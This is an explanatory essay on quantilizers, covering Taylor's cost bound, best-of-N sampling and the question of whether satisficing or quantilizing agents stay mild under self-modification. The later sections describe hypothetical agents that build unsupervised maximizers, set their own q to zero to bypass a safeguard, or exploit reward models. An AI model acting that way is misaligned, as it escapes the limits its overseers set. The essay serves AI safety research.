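# Reflective stability and repeated use of quantilizing agents

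## What a quantilizer is and what its safety bound promises

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks an action at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of actions, instead of taking the one that scores highest. The trusted range might be whatever a human would plausibly do in the same position. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, described the idea in 2015. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is listed under *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

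The design is attractive because of a short proof that, however badly the designers have specified the agent's goal, the harm they should expect from one of its decisions is at most a known multiple of the harm they would expect from the trusted range itself. Much of the later writing is about whether such an agent would keep quantilizing once it could rewrite itself or build other agents, what happens to the guarantee over many decisions, and how large the "best few per cent" should be. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a good deal of this discussion, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build.

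### The trouble with taking the best action

Theorists usually model an ideal agent as a maximizer of expected utility. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the available action with the highest average number, weighting outcomes by their probability. But people have to write the utility function, and they leave things out. *New paper*, MIRI's 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't include market crashes. This agent would make the most profitable trade even if it caused a crash.

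Much weaker systems already behave this way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game steered in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over, because falling covered a short distance quickly.

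When designers leave something out of an objective, the damage tends to be worst among the highest-ranked actions. A boat that doesn't have to finish the race can collect more boosts than one that does. Similarly, actions that ignore what the designers forgot have an advantage in scoring well on what they remembered. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates this with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine. Someone who searches as hard as possible for the top apple by a slightly wrong standard may pick the rotten one. Quantilizing keeps some of the safety of the random pick while still favouring good apples.

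### The selection rule

The rule needs a base probability distribution γ over actions, the stated utility function U, and a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. The designers trust γ in the sense that they would accept the consequences of letting the agent draw from it blindly.

The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility under U. Starting from the top, it adds up the actions' probabilities under γ until the total reaches q, then discards the rest. It divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they again add up to 1, and draws one action from the resulting distribution.

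The action at the cut-off usually falls only partly within the top fraction, and the quantilizer counts only that part of its probability. Suppose γ gives the best of three actions 4 per cent, the middle one 10 per cent and the worst 86 per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.4 (4 per cent divided by 0.1). Only 6 of the middle action's 10 percentage points fit within the top 10 per cent, so the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.6 and never takes the worst action.

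"The top tenth" therefore means a tenth of the probability under γ, however many actions that covers. Listing one action under a thousand slightly different wordings does not push other actions out of the top tenth, provided the wordings split the probability that γ gave to the original.

At every q, the agent chooses only from the support of γ, the actions to which γ gives a probability above zero. At q = 1 it discards none of these actions, so it imitates γ. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that takes the best of them. For values in between, MIRI describes the agent as behaving like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. MIRI also presents the rule as a formal version of satisficing, the older idea of accepting any action whose expected utility passes a threshold.

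One of MIRI's examples is a system assigned to cure cancer. It could bring cancer rates down by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and a badly written U might rank that plan first. A human would almost never do this, so its probability under γ is tiny, say one in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise that to at most one in a hundred million, while a maximizer would be certain to choose the plan if U ranked it first.

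### The cost bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action a, meaning the harm it does that U leaves out, and assume that c(a) is never negative. Let k be the average of c when the agent draws actions at random from γ. Nobody has to know which actions cause this harm.

If Q(a) is the probability that a q-quantilizer takes action a, the proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a

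Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a) = k/q

The first line follows from the selection rule, which divides the probability of each action above the cut-off by q and gives every other action at most γ(a)/q. So the likelihood ratio Q(a)/γ(a), which measures how many times more probable an action has become, never exceeds 1/q. Multiplying both sides of the first line by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second. The expected hidden cost of the decision is therefore at most k/q, which is ten times the base level for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

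The argument uses U only to rank actions, so the bound is the same whether U is nearly right or perverse. It also holds for every hidden cost function whose average under γ is k. But it limits only the average cost, so any single draw can still be the worst action in the top fraction.

The proof fails without the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half the actions under γ carry a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. If an action is drawn at random from γ, the expected hidden cost is zero. If U ranks all the harmful actions first, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from those, and its expected hidden cost is 1,000. MIRI concedes a problem of this sort when it says that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to allow hidden benefits up to some ceiling, which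 worsens the guarantee by (1 − q)/q times the ceiling. This extra term is 1,000 in the example above, where q = 0.5 and the ceiling is 1,000. When the ceiling is zero, the term disappears and the result is Taylor's original bound.

### A thousand actions, one of them harmful

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely under γ. The action ranked highest under U has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other 999 have none, so the base level k is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. To compare benefit with cost, let U run from 1 for the lowest-ranked action to 1,000 for the highest, in the same units as the cost.

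| Rule | Chance of the harmful action | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | U minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ (q = 1) | 0.1% | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the top hundred actions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the harmful one, and its average hidden cost is 10. It gives up about 5 per cent of the attainable U to avoid 99 per cent of the maximizer's hidden cost. The values of U are arbitrary, and a different scale would change the last column but not the cost column.

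Both quantilizers reach the bound of k/q exactly here because the harmful action ranks at the top. If it had ranked five-hundredth, neither would have chosen it, and they would have caused no hidden harm. The bound is a maximum, which an agent reaches when all the hidden harm comes from actions that it has made 1/q times as likely.

### Why this rule and no other

A designer could limit the likelihood ratio in many ways, for instance by drawing from γ most of the time and maximizing occasionally. Taylor showed that, among all strategies whose likelihood ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U.

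Under the cap, each action a can have probability at most γ(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. To maximize expected U, the agent gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until it has assigned all the probability. The resulting distribution is the q-quantilizer.

Protection against every pattern of hidden cost requires a cap on the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent makes some action 50 times as likely as γ does. If the entire hidden cost falls on that action, scaled so that its average under γ is k, the agent's expected cost is 50k. In general, a strategy's worst-case expected cost is k times its largest likelihood ratio, and it has no limit if the strategy gives any probability to an action outside the support of γ.

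Carey applies this reasoning to a more familiar design, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of two scores, one for utility and one for resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent still chooses a single action. If that action has a probability of one in a million under γ, the likelihood ratio is a million, however heavily the designers weighted resemblance. If the actions form a continuum, each has probability zero under γ, and the worst case is unbounded.

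The optimality result assumes that designers know only the hidden cost's average under γ. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they were sure that only trades above a certain size could cause a crash, they could forbid those trades and maximize over the rest.

### The same rule as a defence against a wrong estimate

In January 2016 Taylor interpreted the mathematics a second way, as an answer to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimize hard for it. In this interpretation, U is an estimate of the true utility V, and the designers know only that the average gap between U and V under γ is at most k.

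The agent chooses a distribution over actions, and an imaginary adversary then chooses V, within that limit on the average gap, to make the agent's result as bad as possible. Making V higher than U anywhere would only help the agent, so the adversary makes every error an overestimate. The gap U − V is therefore never negative and averages at most k under γ, which makes it the hidden cost of the earlier proof.

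The adversary does the most damage by using the whole allowance on the action with the largest likelihood ratio. In the thousand-action example, the allowance of 1 permits an overestimate of 1,000 on a single action of probability 1/1,000. The agent responds best by keeping its largest ratio low while getting as much U as it can, and the strategy that does this is a quantilizer for some value of q. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of zero. If even the best quantilizer cannot guarantee more than zero, the agent should not act.

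This version is probably closer to what designers can reasonably believe. They can seldom list the harms their utility function omits, but they may well have compared it with their own judgement on ordinary cases. The adversary is a pessimistic assumption, since nothing in nature arranges errors to hurt the agent. However, a thorough search for high values of U has some of the same effect, because the actions with high values of U include some that U overestimates.

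### Sampling, and the best of N

Nobody can rank every action open to an agent in a realistic setting, but one can draw N actions from γ, score each with U, and pick one of the best m at random. With N = 100 and m = 10, this approximates a 0.1-quantilizer.

The cost bound still holds under the approximation. Each of the N draws has probability γ(a) of being action a, and a draw among the best m has a 1/m chance of being the final pick. So the agent does a with probability at most N·γ(a)/m, and the likelihood ratio is at most N/m, here 10. The approximation loses some utility, since the best ten of a hundred draws do not always belong to the top tenth of γ. It also takes computation, since a quantilizer with q = 0.001 needs at least a thousand draws to pick one action.

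Setting m = 1 gives best-of-N, a common way of improving the output of language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as drawing n responses from a reference model, ranking them with a reward function and returning the top one. The reference model corresponds to γ and the reward function to U. The paper also shows that best-of-n returns a given response with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than that response and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When no two responses have the same reward, F − F⁻ is the response's own probability under the reference model, and factoring the expression shows that the result is at most n times that probability.

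Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer thus both cap the likelihood ratio at 10, but the ratio varies differently across the ranking. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the best-of-n ratio for continuous rewards as n·Fⁿ⁻¹. For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top of the ranking, about 3.9 at the ninetieth percentile and about 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it. In the thousand-action example, best-of-10 has an expected hidden cost of 9.96, practically the same as the quantilizer's 10, but its expected U is about 910, compared with 950.5 for the quantilizer. Taylor's optimality result predicts a shortfall of this kind.

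The ceiling of n can also be very loose. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The better answer can at most double in probability, even when n is in the thousands.

Language-model researchers usually measure drift from the reference model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averaged over the new policy. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10. A small KL divergence does not by itself supply the cost bound, because the proof needs a ceiling on the largest likelihood ratio. Best-of-n has such a ceiling, but other policies with a small KL divergence may not. If a policy raises one action's probability from one in a million under γ to one in a hundred and scales the others down to fit, the KL divergence is only about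 0.08, yet the expected cost grows ten-thousandfold if all the hidden cost comes from that action.

Even so, best-of-n can go wrong in the way the January 2016 reading describes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the method is open to reward hacking, where poor responses get high scores, when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples. The ceiling limits the expected damage to n times the average error, so the limit rises with every extra sample. To address this, the paper subtracts a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. Unlike a quantilizer, this method uses information about where the scores are unreliable.

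Carey approximated a quantilizer differently, by training neural networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The bound does not strictly apply to these networks, because they reproduce the top fraction imperfectly and the demonstrations are only a sample from γ. Given a sampler for γ, however, the draw-and-pick procedure takes a few lines of code. The LessWrong page's doubt about building a quantilizer therefore applies more to choosing γ than to the algorithm.

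### What the bound takes for granted

MIRI's announcement acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify γ, because the safety guarantee is relative to γ. If the harmful action among the thousand had a hidden cost of a million, k would be 1,000 and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost would be 10,000. The theorem would still hold, but nobody would want to run the agent.

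An error in the probability γ gives an action changes that action's contribution to k by the same factor. Suppose the designers train a model of human behaviour to serve as γ, and the model gives some disastrous action a probability of one in a million when real people would take it once in a billion times. That action then contributes a thousand times as much to k as the designers think, and the quantilizer can multiply this contribution by a further 1/q. Taylor's theorems assume a trusted distribution and an estimate of the expected error under it. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would make the estimate.

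MIRI also concedes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor 1/q applies to a single draw. If an agent quantilizes separately at each decision, the likelihood ratios multiply, so it can make a particular sequence of actions far more than 1/q times as likely as γ would.

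## Reflective stability and why a satisficer may build a maximizer

A single decision can also determine how later decisions are made, because an agent that can write code, delegate work or edit its own program can create another decision-maker, called a subagent. Suppose someone asks an agent to get one car painted pink without going to great lengths. The agent writes a program that searches for the actions most likely to result in a pink car, runs it, and then does nothing more. The agent has followed its instructions, since writing the program took little effort. But the program was not told to limit its own effort, so it may go to any length to get the car painted.

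Taylor et al. (2016) use "mild optimization" to name the problem of designing a system that optimizes no more than it has to. They note that many AI systems of the time were mild simply because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else. One proposal for keeping more capable systems mild was satisficing, an idea from Herbert Simon (1956) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested for AI. Taylor et al. illustrate its weakness, which Bostrom acknowledges, with an agent that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and accepts any strategy with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which could easily meet that threshold.

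People use the word "satisficing" for two different designs. *Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, a former reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, distinguishes them using the pink car example. In the first design, the agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function that is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add no utility, but the agent is still a maximizer. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, so it always has a reason to do more. In the second design, the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a threshold. It can stop at a modest plan, but it may also choose an extreme one. "Satisficer" here means an agent of the second kind.

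### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, another Arbital entry, defines the property that the threshold rule lacks. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or change its own code, it builds only successors that think the same way in that respect. Reflective consistency is weaker. A reflectively consistent agent approves of a successor like itself, meaning only that its decision rule permits building one, but it may approve of other kinds too.

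An agent whose utility function counts only paperclips is reflectively stable in its goal. It should expect fewer paperclips if it builds a successor that cares about something else, so building that successor scores badly. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* makes the same point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now.

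This reasoning depends on how the agent evaluates its own future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the older argument that intelligent agents will preserve their goals, and look for cases where it fails. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function instead could score well by switching to an easier goal.

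An expected-utility satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It approves of building another satisficer if it expects the result to reach the threshold, but it may also approve of building a maximizer for the same reason.

Reflective stability matters when a safety argument depends on some feature of the agent. It is not a merit in itself, since a paperclip maximizer that remains one forever is stable but not a success. Arbital's *Other-izing*, a page on the search for a better decision rule, points out that an analysis of a satisficer may stop applying once the agent modifies itself. Even an agent that leaves its core program alone might add non-satisficing parts to its reasoning or its surroundings.

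### Armstrong's argument

In October 2011 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a bolder claim in a LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is an agent whose utility U is the number of paperclips, with a threshold of 9. The agent meets this threshold once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Armstrong starts by comparing a maximizer with an otherwise equivalent satisficer:

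E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

The satisficer sometimes departs from the maximizer's choice, and loses some expected U when it does. Armstrong excludes cases where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might do better by making modest demands, since an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition and could fail. But a maximizer that foresaw the opposition could also make modest demands. The inequality fails only if the penalty depends on how the agent decides, regardless of what it does.

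Suppose that the satisficer knows a strategy S that would reach its threshold. It could carry out S, or it could turn itself into a maximizer that knows S and would follow it unless it found something better. If the conversion is reliable and takes few resources, the second plan also reaches the threshold.

Armstrong's last premise is that conversion is the easier way to reach the threshold, because S may be complicated, while an agent that already improves its own code should find the conversion simple. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless "exceedingly well programmed criteria" prevent the conversion.

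The argument supports the claim that a satisficer has no objection to building a maximizer well. The claim requires only that the agent can build one and expects it to reach the threshold. It doesn't require Armstrong's inequality, because a clumsy maximizer that did worse than the satisficer would still be acceptable if it reached the threshold. The inequality adds a reason to expect that a maximizer will reach the threshold whenever a good strategy is available.

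The title makes a stronger claim, that the satisficer is drawn to the conversion. For that, the agent must also prefer easier plans to harder ones, and a threshold on expected utility contains no such preference. One commenter proposed that satisficers usually want to be satisfied quickly. Another replied that the designer should then write this into the rule, which would produce a maximizer of speed. Another commenter asked why an agent that could already reach its threshold as a satisficer would bother to change. The reply was that conversion reaches the threshold by itself, whereas staying a satisficer might not. This gives the agent a reason to convert only when staying a satisficer would fall short of the threshold.

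### When only a maximizer will do

A commenter, BruceyB, gave such a case, and Armstrong added a pointer to it in his post. Sally the Satisficer, with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. She knows she will accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the 9 to get 10, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

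Breaking the tie differently would hardly help. If Sally turned down the 9 paperclips with probability p, her expected total would be 8.5 + p/2, which falls short of 9 unless she always turns them down (p = 1).

Her difficulty comes from applying the threshold again at each decision. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy before the toss could adopt "refuse the 9" and keep to it without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would often behave as a maximizer. He added that one with limited computing power might still turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. A commenter made the fair point that a strategy-choosing satisficer remains closer to the original design than a pure maximizer does, because it can still use its old tie-breaking rule when several strategies meet the threshold. In Sally's game,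 only the best strategy meets it. With a threshold of 8.5, she could have accepted the first prize and had no reason to change.

The longest exchange in the comments was about whether Armstrong had described satisficers properly. His critic thought the utility function itself should include the cap, so that paperclips beyond the ninth would add nothing. With utility capped at 9, both of Sally's strategies are worth 8.5, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, which is enough to pass Armstrong's threshold, but the cap makes it practically worthless.

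Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximizer. It would not pile up paperclips, but it might obsessively count the ones it had to be more certain of the number. The two agreed that satisficers either are maximizers or tend to become them, depending on the definition, and that their remaining disagreement was only about wording. I think they conceded too much if "tend to become" means more than "are allowed by the rule to become", because Sally's case needs a threshold so high that ordinary satisficing cannot reach it.

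Another commenter saw a different danger, arguing that a simple and effective way to satisfice is fairly often to build a maximizing "minion" that gathers resources. The minion may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs, because the satisficer then has no reason to switch it off. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again would not fix this. A further reply pointed out that an agent under that requirement could blind itself or shut down once it had passed the threshold, since its estimate could never drop without new information.

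### A threshold of 90

Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 90. It can do the job directly, with an expected utility of 92, or build a maximizer to do it, with an expected utility of 99. The rule permits both plans and does not determine which one the agent takes.

No threshold can admit the direct plan at 92 and exclude the maximizer at 99, and a threshold of 95 leaves only the maximizer.

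The outcome therefore depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds, the outcome depends on the order of its search. If it takes the best one, it is itself a maximizer. If it picks at random from a list, the odds depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. For example, if the list has one direct plan and ten variants of the plan to build a maximizer, the agent builds a maximizer ten times out of eleven.

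Choosing the plan that passes by the smallest margin selects the direct plan here, but it does not reliably rule out building a maximizer. Suppose that the attempt to build one has only a 92 per cent chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails. Its expected utility is then 0.92 × 99, or about 91, and the smallest-margin rule selects it over the direct plan. A rule with an upper limit, which accepted only plans worth between 90 and 95, would admit it too. Both rules fail because plans with very different methods can have the same expected utility under U.

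Armstrong returned to the subject in March 2015 with a post titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. LessWrong lists it under *Satisficer*, along with two posts from the following week on how to define and create a limited satisficer.

### What a better rule would have to exclude

*Mild optimization* treats reflective stability as the key subproblem. Under a satisfactory rule, an agent's solution would not count as mild if the agent replaced its mild part with a maximizer, however little work that took. The same would apply if it built a second AI that optimizes hard, or deliberately created what the page calls daemons, which are optimizing processes in the environment or inside the agent itself. The rule would have to attribute their optimizing power to the agent that created them. The agent could still build helpers as mild as itself.

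A ban on building maximizers would be hard to write, because even simple devices and single steps of reasoning can involve optimization. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which forces one part of the world towards a particular temperature. At many steps in its reasoning, an agent could as easily take the highest-ranked option as a random high-ranked one. According to the page, a satisficer might stay mild if all its reasoning ran on fixed, known algorithms and it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, but those limits rule out most of what people would want from a capable agent.

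The rule must also be practical. A real agent cannot compute the expected utility of every possible action, so Arbital looks for an alternative to maximizing. Satisficing is easier to compute but can be wasteful. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that has a policy worth 0.98 may mix in a 3 per cent chance of a policy worth nothing and still meet the threshold. Arbital also considers the "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer can approve of another meliorizer, but it can also approve of becoming a maximizer if that has higher expected utility. Ideally, designers could also set how hard the agent optimizes, and that setting would survive self-modification.

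*Mild optimization* presents quantilizing as a "weird idea" that might be incremental progress towards such a rule. It also cautions that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would probably fall short of them. Quantilizing is attractive because a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, does not treat becoming a maximizer as just another acceptable plan. In the example above, a satisficer only compares 92 and 99 with its threshold. A quantilizer also weighs each plan by its probability under γ, so MIRI expects it to avoid delegating to a maximizer if γ gives that plan a very low probability, even where the maximizer would score higher.

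## Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer or rewrite itself

The argument that a quantilizer would not hand its work to a maximizer goes back to MIRI's 2015 announcement. Maximizing and quantilizing may both be good ways to satisfice, but maximizing need not be a good way to quantilize, provided that delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under γ. MIRI reasons the same way about seizing control of resources, which a very capable system might otherwise do by default. MIRI claims only that quantilization "can potentially avoid" the objection to satisficing.

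The simplest test is a single decision in which one available action is to build a maximizer of U and give it the task. An agent could also assemble a maximizer through many small steps, none of them unusual, but that is a problem about repeated decisions.

### What the cap on probability achieves

Let ε be the total probability that γ assigns to all plans for building a maximizer. A q-quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as γ does, so it builds a maximizer with probability at most ε/q. If a person in the agent's position would build one once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one at most once in 10,000 times.

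The agent reaches this limit when building a maximizer ranks above everything else under U. In that case the chances are as follows.

| Probability under γ (ε) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | certain | certain |

If ε is at least q, plans to build a maximizer fill the whole top fraction, so the agent always carries one out. Lowering q to improve performance also makes this outcome more likely.

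The satisficer with a threshold of 90 had a direct plan worth 92 and a plan to build a maximizer worth 99, and its rule permitted both. If γ gives the direct plan a probability of 99.99 per cent and the maximizer 0.01 per cent, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the direct plan 99 times in 100. This improves on the satisficer, whose rule does not depend on how unusual a plan is.

### What the ranking favours

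The quantilizer still ranks building a maximizer first, because a successor that maximizes U will normally achieve higher expected U than one that quantilizes. Only the resources needed to build the maximizer or the risk of failure can lower the plan's rank. The selection rule does not favor actions that leave the agent a quantilizer.

In *All of drocta's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, the commenter drocta supposes that γ assigns equal probability to building a successor that quantilizes and building one that doesn't, and sees no reason why a quantilizer would pick the first. For example, suppose γ gives each kind of successor a probability of 0.5 per cent, and both rank above all other actions. A 0.01-quantilizer then builds each kind half the time. But if the maximizer ranks higher, a 0.005-quantilizer always builds it, because its top fraction has room for only one of them.

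The 2015 defence therefore puts an upper bound on the probability that a quantilizer builds a maximizer. It doesn't establish reflective stability in the strict sense, which requires that the agent build only successors that decide as it does. If γ gives maximizers a probability of exactly zero, the quantilizer will never build one, but this is because of γ. A maximizer that could choose only from the support of γ would never build one either.

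*Mild optimization* more confidently presents the difference from satisficing as the key idea in quantilizing. The comparison is right so long as plans to build or become a maximizer are rare under γ. But the page also describes a somewhat different design, in which the agent aims for the upper part of the range of outcomes it would expect relative to a null action (roughly, doing nothing).

Whether a quantilizer works over actions or outcomes matters for delegation. Typing a one-line command that starts an optimizer may be an ordinary action for a programmer, but the state of the world that the optimizer brings about would be extremely improbable if the agent did nothing. A quantilizer over actions might therefore issue the command, while one that limited how far it shifted the probabilities of outcomes would have to avoid the result. According to the page, quantilizers can therefore be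 expected to avoid narrowing down the future too much, even to reach outcomes of very high utility, and may fall short in the long run for the same reason.

### Setting q to zero

An agent that can edit its own program could become a maximizer more directly, by changing q. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer can edit its settings once before it chooses among the thousand actions of the earlier example, where the top action does a hidden harm of 1,000. Lowering q to 0.01 would raise its expected U from 950.5 to 995.5, and setting q to zero would raise it to 1,000, so the edits that weaken the safeguard rank highest by U.

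How often the agent makes such an edit depends, again, on γ. If γ sets q to zero once in a million times and otherwise leaves it alone, the agent sets it to zero once in 100,000 times, and the expected hidden cost of the following choice rises from 10 to about 10.01. If γ sets q to zero 2 per cent of the time, the agent does so 20 per cent of the time, and the expected cost is 208. At 10 per cent, the agent always does so, and the cost is 1,000. These figures cover only one later choice, but an agent that had rewritten itself would keep maximizing after that.

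drocta suggested that a γ drawn from human behaviour might exclude this edit altogether. People are presumably not quantilizers, so "stop being a quantilizer" is not among the things they do, although "create a successor agent" could be. This works if γ covers a narrow set of actions that people perform through a particular interface. It is less secure if the agent works by typing at a computer. A person at the same keyboard could open a settings file and change a number, and a model of that person's typing would give those keystrokes some probability.

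### Counting what the successor does

The discussion so far has left designers to determine ε themselves. Jeremy Gillen argued that the assumption behind the cost bound already limits ε. He made the argument in a comment on Diffractor's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), a LessWrong post about goals that would give an agent a lasting reason to randomize.

The hidden cost of a policy can include everything that its subagents go on to do. Let B be the set of policies that build an optimizer whose later actions have an expected hidden cost of at least C. Hidden costs are never negative, so these policies alone contribute at least γ(B)·C to the base level k. It follows that

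γ(B) ≤ k/C

Q(B) ≤ k/(q·C)

With k = 1 and C = 1,000,000, γ can give the policies that build a harmful optimizer a total probability of at most one in a million, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks one with a probability of at most one in 10,000. For a fixed k, the more harm an optimizer would do, the rarer the policies that build it must be.

Gillen concluded that a normal quantilizer is reflectively stable if the bound holds and the agent chooses one policy at the start and follows it. He expected it to be stable under the same bound if the agent quantilized each action in turn.

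The derivation is sound, but it covers only harmful optimizers. An agent could replace itself with a harmless maximizer half the time without violating the bound, and it would not be stable in Arbital's sense. Under Gillen's more specific definition, a stable agent whose decision process contains a safeguard against Goodhart's law, such as randomizing, almost never follows a plan that bypasses the safeguard. Unlike Arbital's definition, this one allows rare exceptions, so it could be met by showing that such plans are improbable. But a harmless maximizer also bypasses the safeguard, so the derivation falls slightly short of this definition too. The gap hardly matters for safety, because the concern is harmful successors.

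### Goals scored by the worst case

Diffractor had reached a similar conclusion by a different route, in a post that starts from a standard objection to any design that randomizes. The expected utility of a random choice is the average of the expected utilities of the options it could select, so it can't exceed that of the best option. An agent that evaluates itself by expected U therefore has a reason to remove its own randomness as soon as it can rewrite itself. Diffractor accepts this for any agent with an ordinary utility function and proposes giving the agent a different kind of goal.

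That goal is an infrafunction, which scores a plan by the worst result it gets across a set of utility functions. Suppose the set contains two functions, and action A is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while action B is the reverse. Either action alone has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of ½ under both functions. The agent would therefore do worse if it stopped randomizing and always took the same action.

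To get a quantilizer, the set has to contain every utility function V whose average gap from U, measured under γ, is at most k. Diffractor credits this result to Taylor and to Vanessa Kosoy, who has also written on quantilizing. It uses the same reasoning as Taylor's imaginary adversary, who spends the whole allowance on the action with the largest likelihood ratio. A way of choosing then has the worst-case score

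expected U − k × (largest likelihood ratio)

and a quantilizer gets the highest score. With k = 1 in the thousand-action example, a maximizer makes one action 1,000 times as likely as γ does, so it scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The best quantilizer draws from about the top 45 actions and scores 978 − 22.2, or about 955.8.

An agent with this goal has reason not to become a U-maximizer or delegate to one, since its score would fall from 955.8 to 0. A plain quantilizer compares the same two options by expected U, which is 978 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer, so it ranks the maximizer first. The two agents would behave identically when choosing among the thousand actions, but they differ when choosing which agent makes the next decision.

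The result depends on what the agent assumes about errors in U. Diffractor generalizes the limit on the average gap to a family of other measures. One of them squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root. This counts large errors more heavily, so the adversary can't concentrate as much harm on one action. The most extreme measure in the family is the largest gap anywhere in the support of γ. Setting each limit to 1 in the thousand-action example gives these scores.

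| What is at most 1 | Largest error on one action | Worst case for the maximizer | Worst case for a draw from the top 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1,000 | 0 | 955.8 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 31.6 | 968.4 | 973.3 |
| Largest gap | 1 | 999 | 977 |

Under the last assumption, the agent should maximize over the support of γ, and it would not object to a successor that did the same. The middle assumption favours a compromise, in which an action's probability rises in proportion to how far its U exceeds a threshold. So a worst-case goal gives the agent a reason to keep randomizing as it does only if the agent believes that U could be badly wrong in a few places. Other random rules may require other beliefs. Diffractor did not know, for instance, what uncertainty would lead an agent to use softmax, a common rule that gives every action some chance but favours those with higher scores.

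### Keeping the goal after new observations

An agent might start with a worst-case goal and then abandon it after learning something. Diffractor gives a rule for updating the goal that removes the incentive to do this, but the agent must take into account what it would have done in situations that did not arise.

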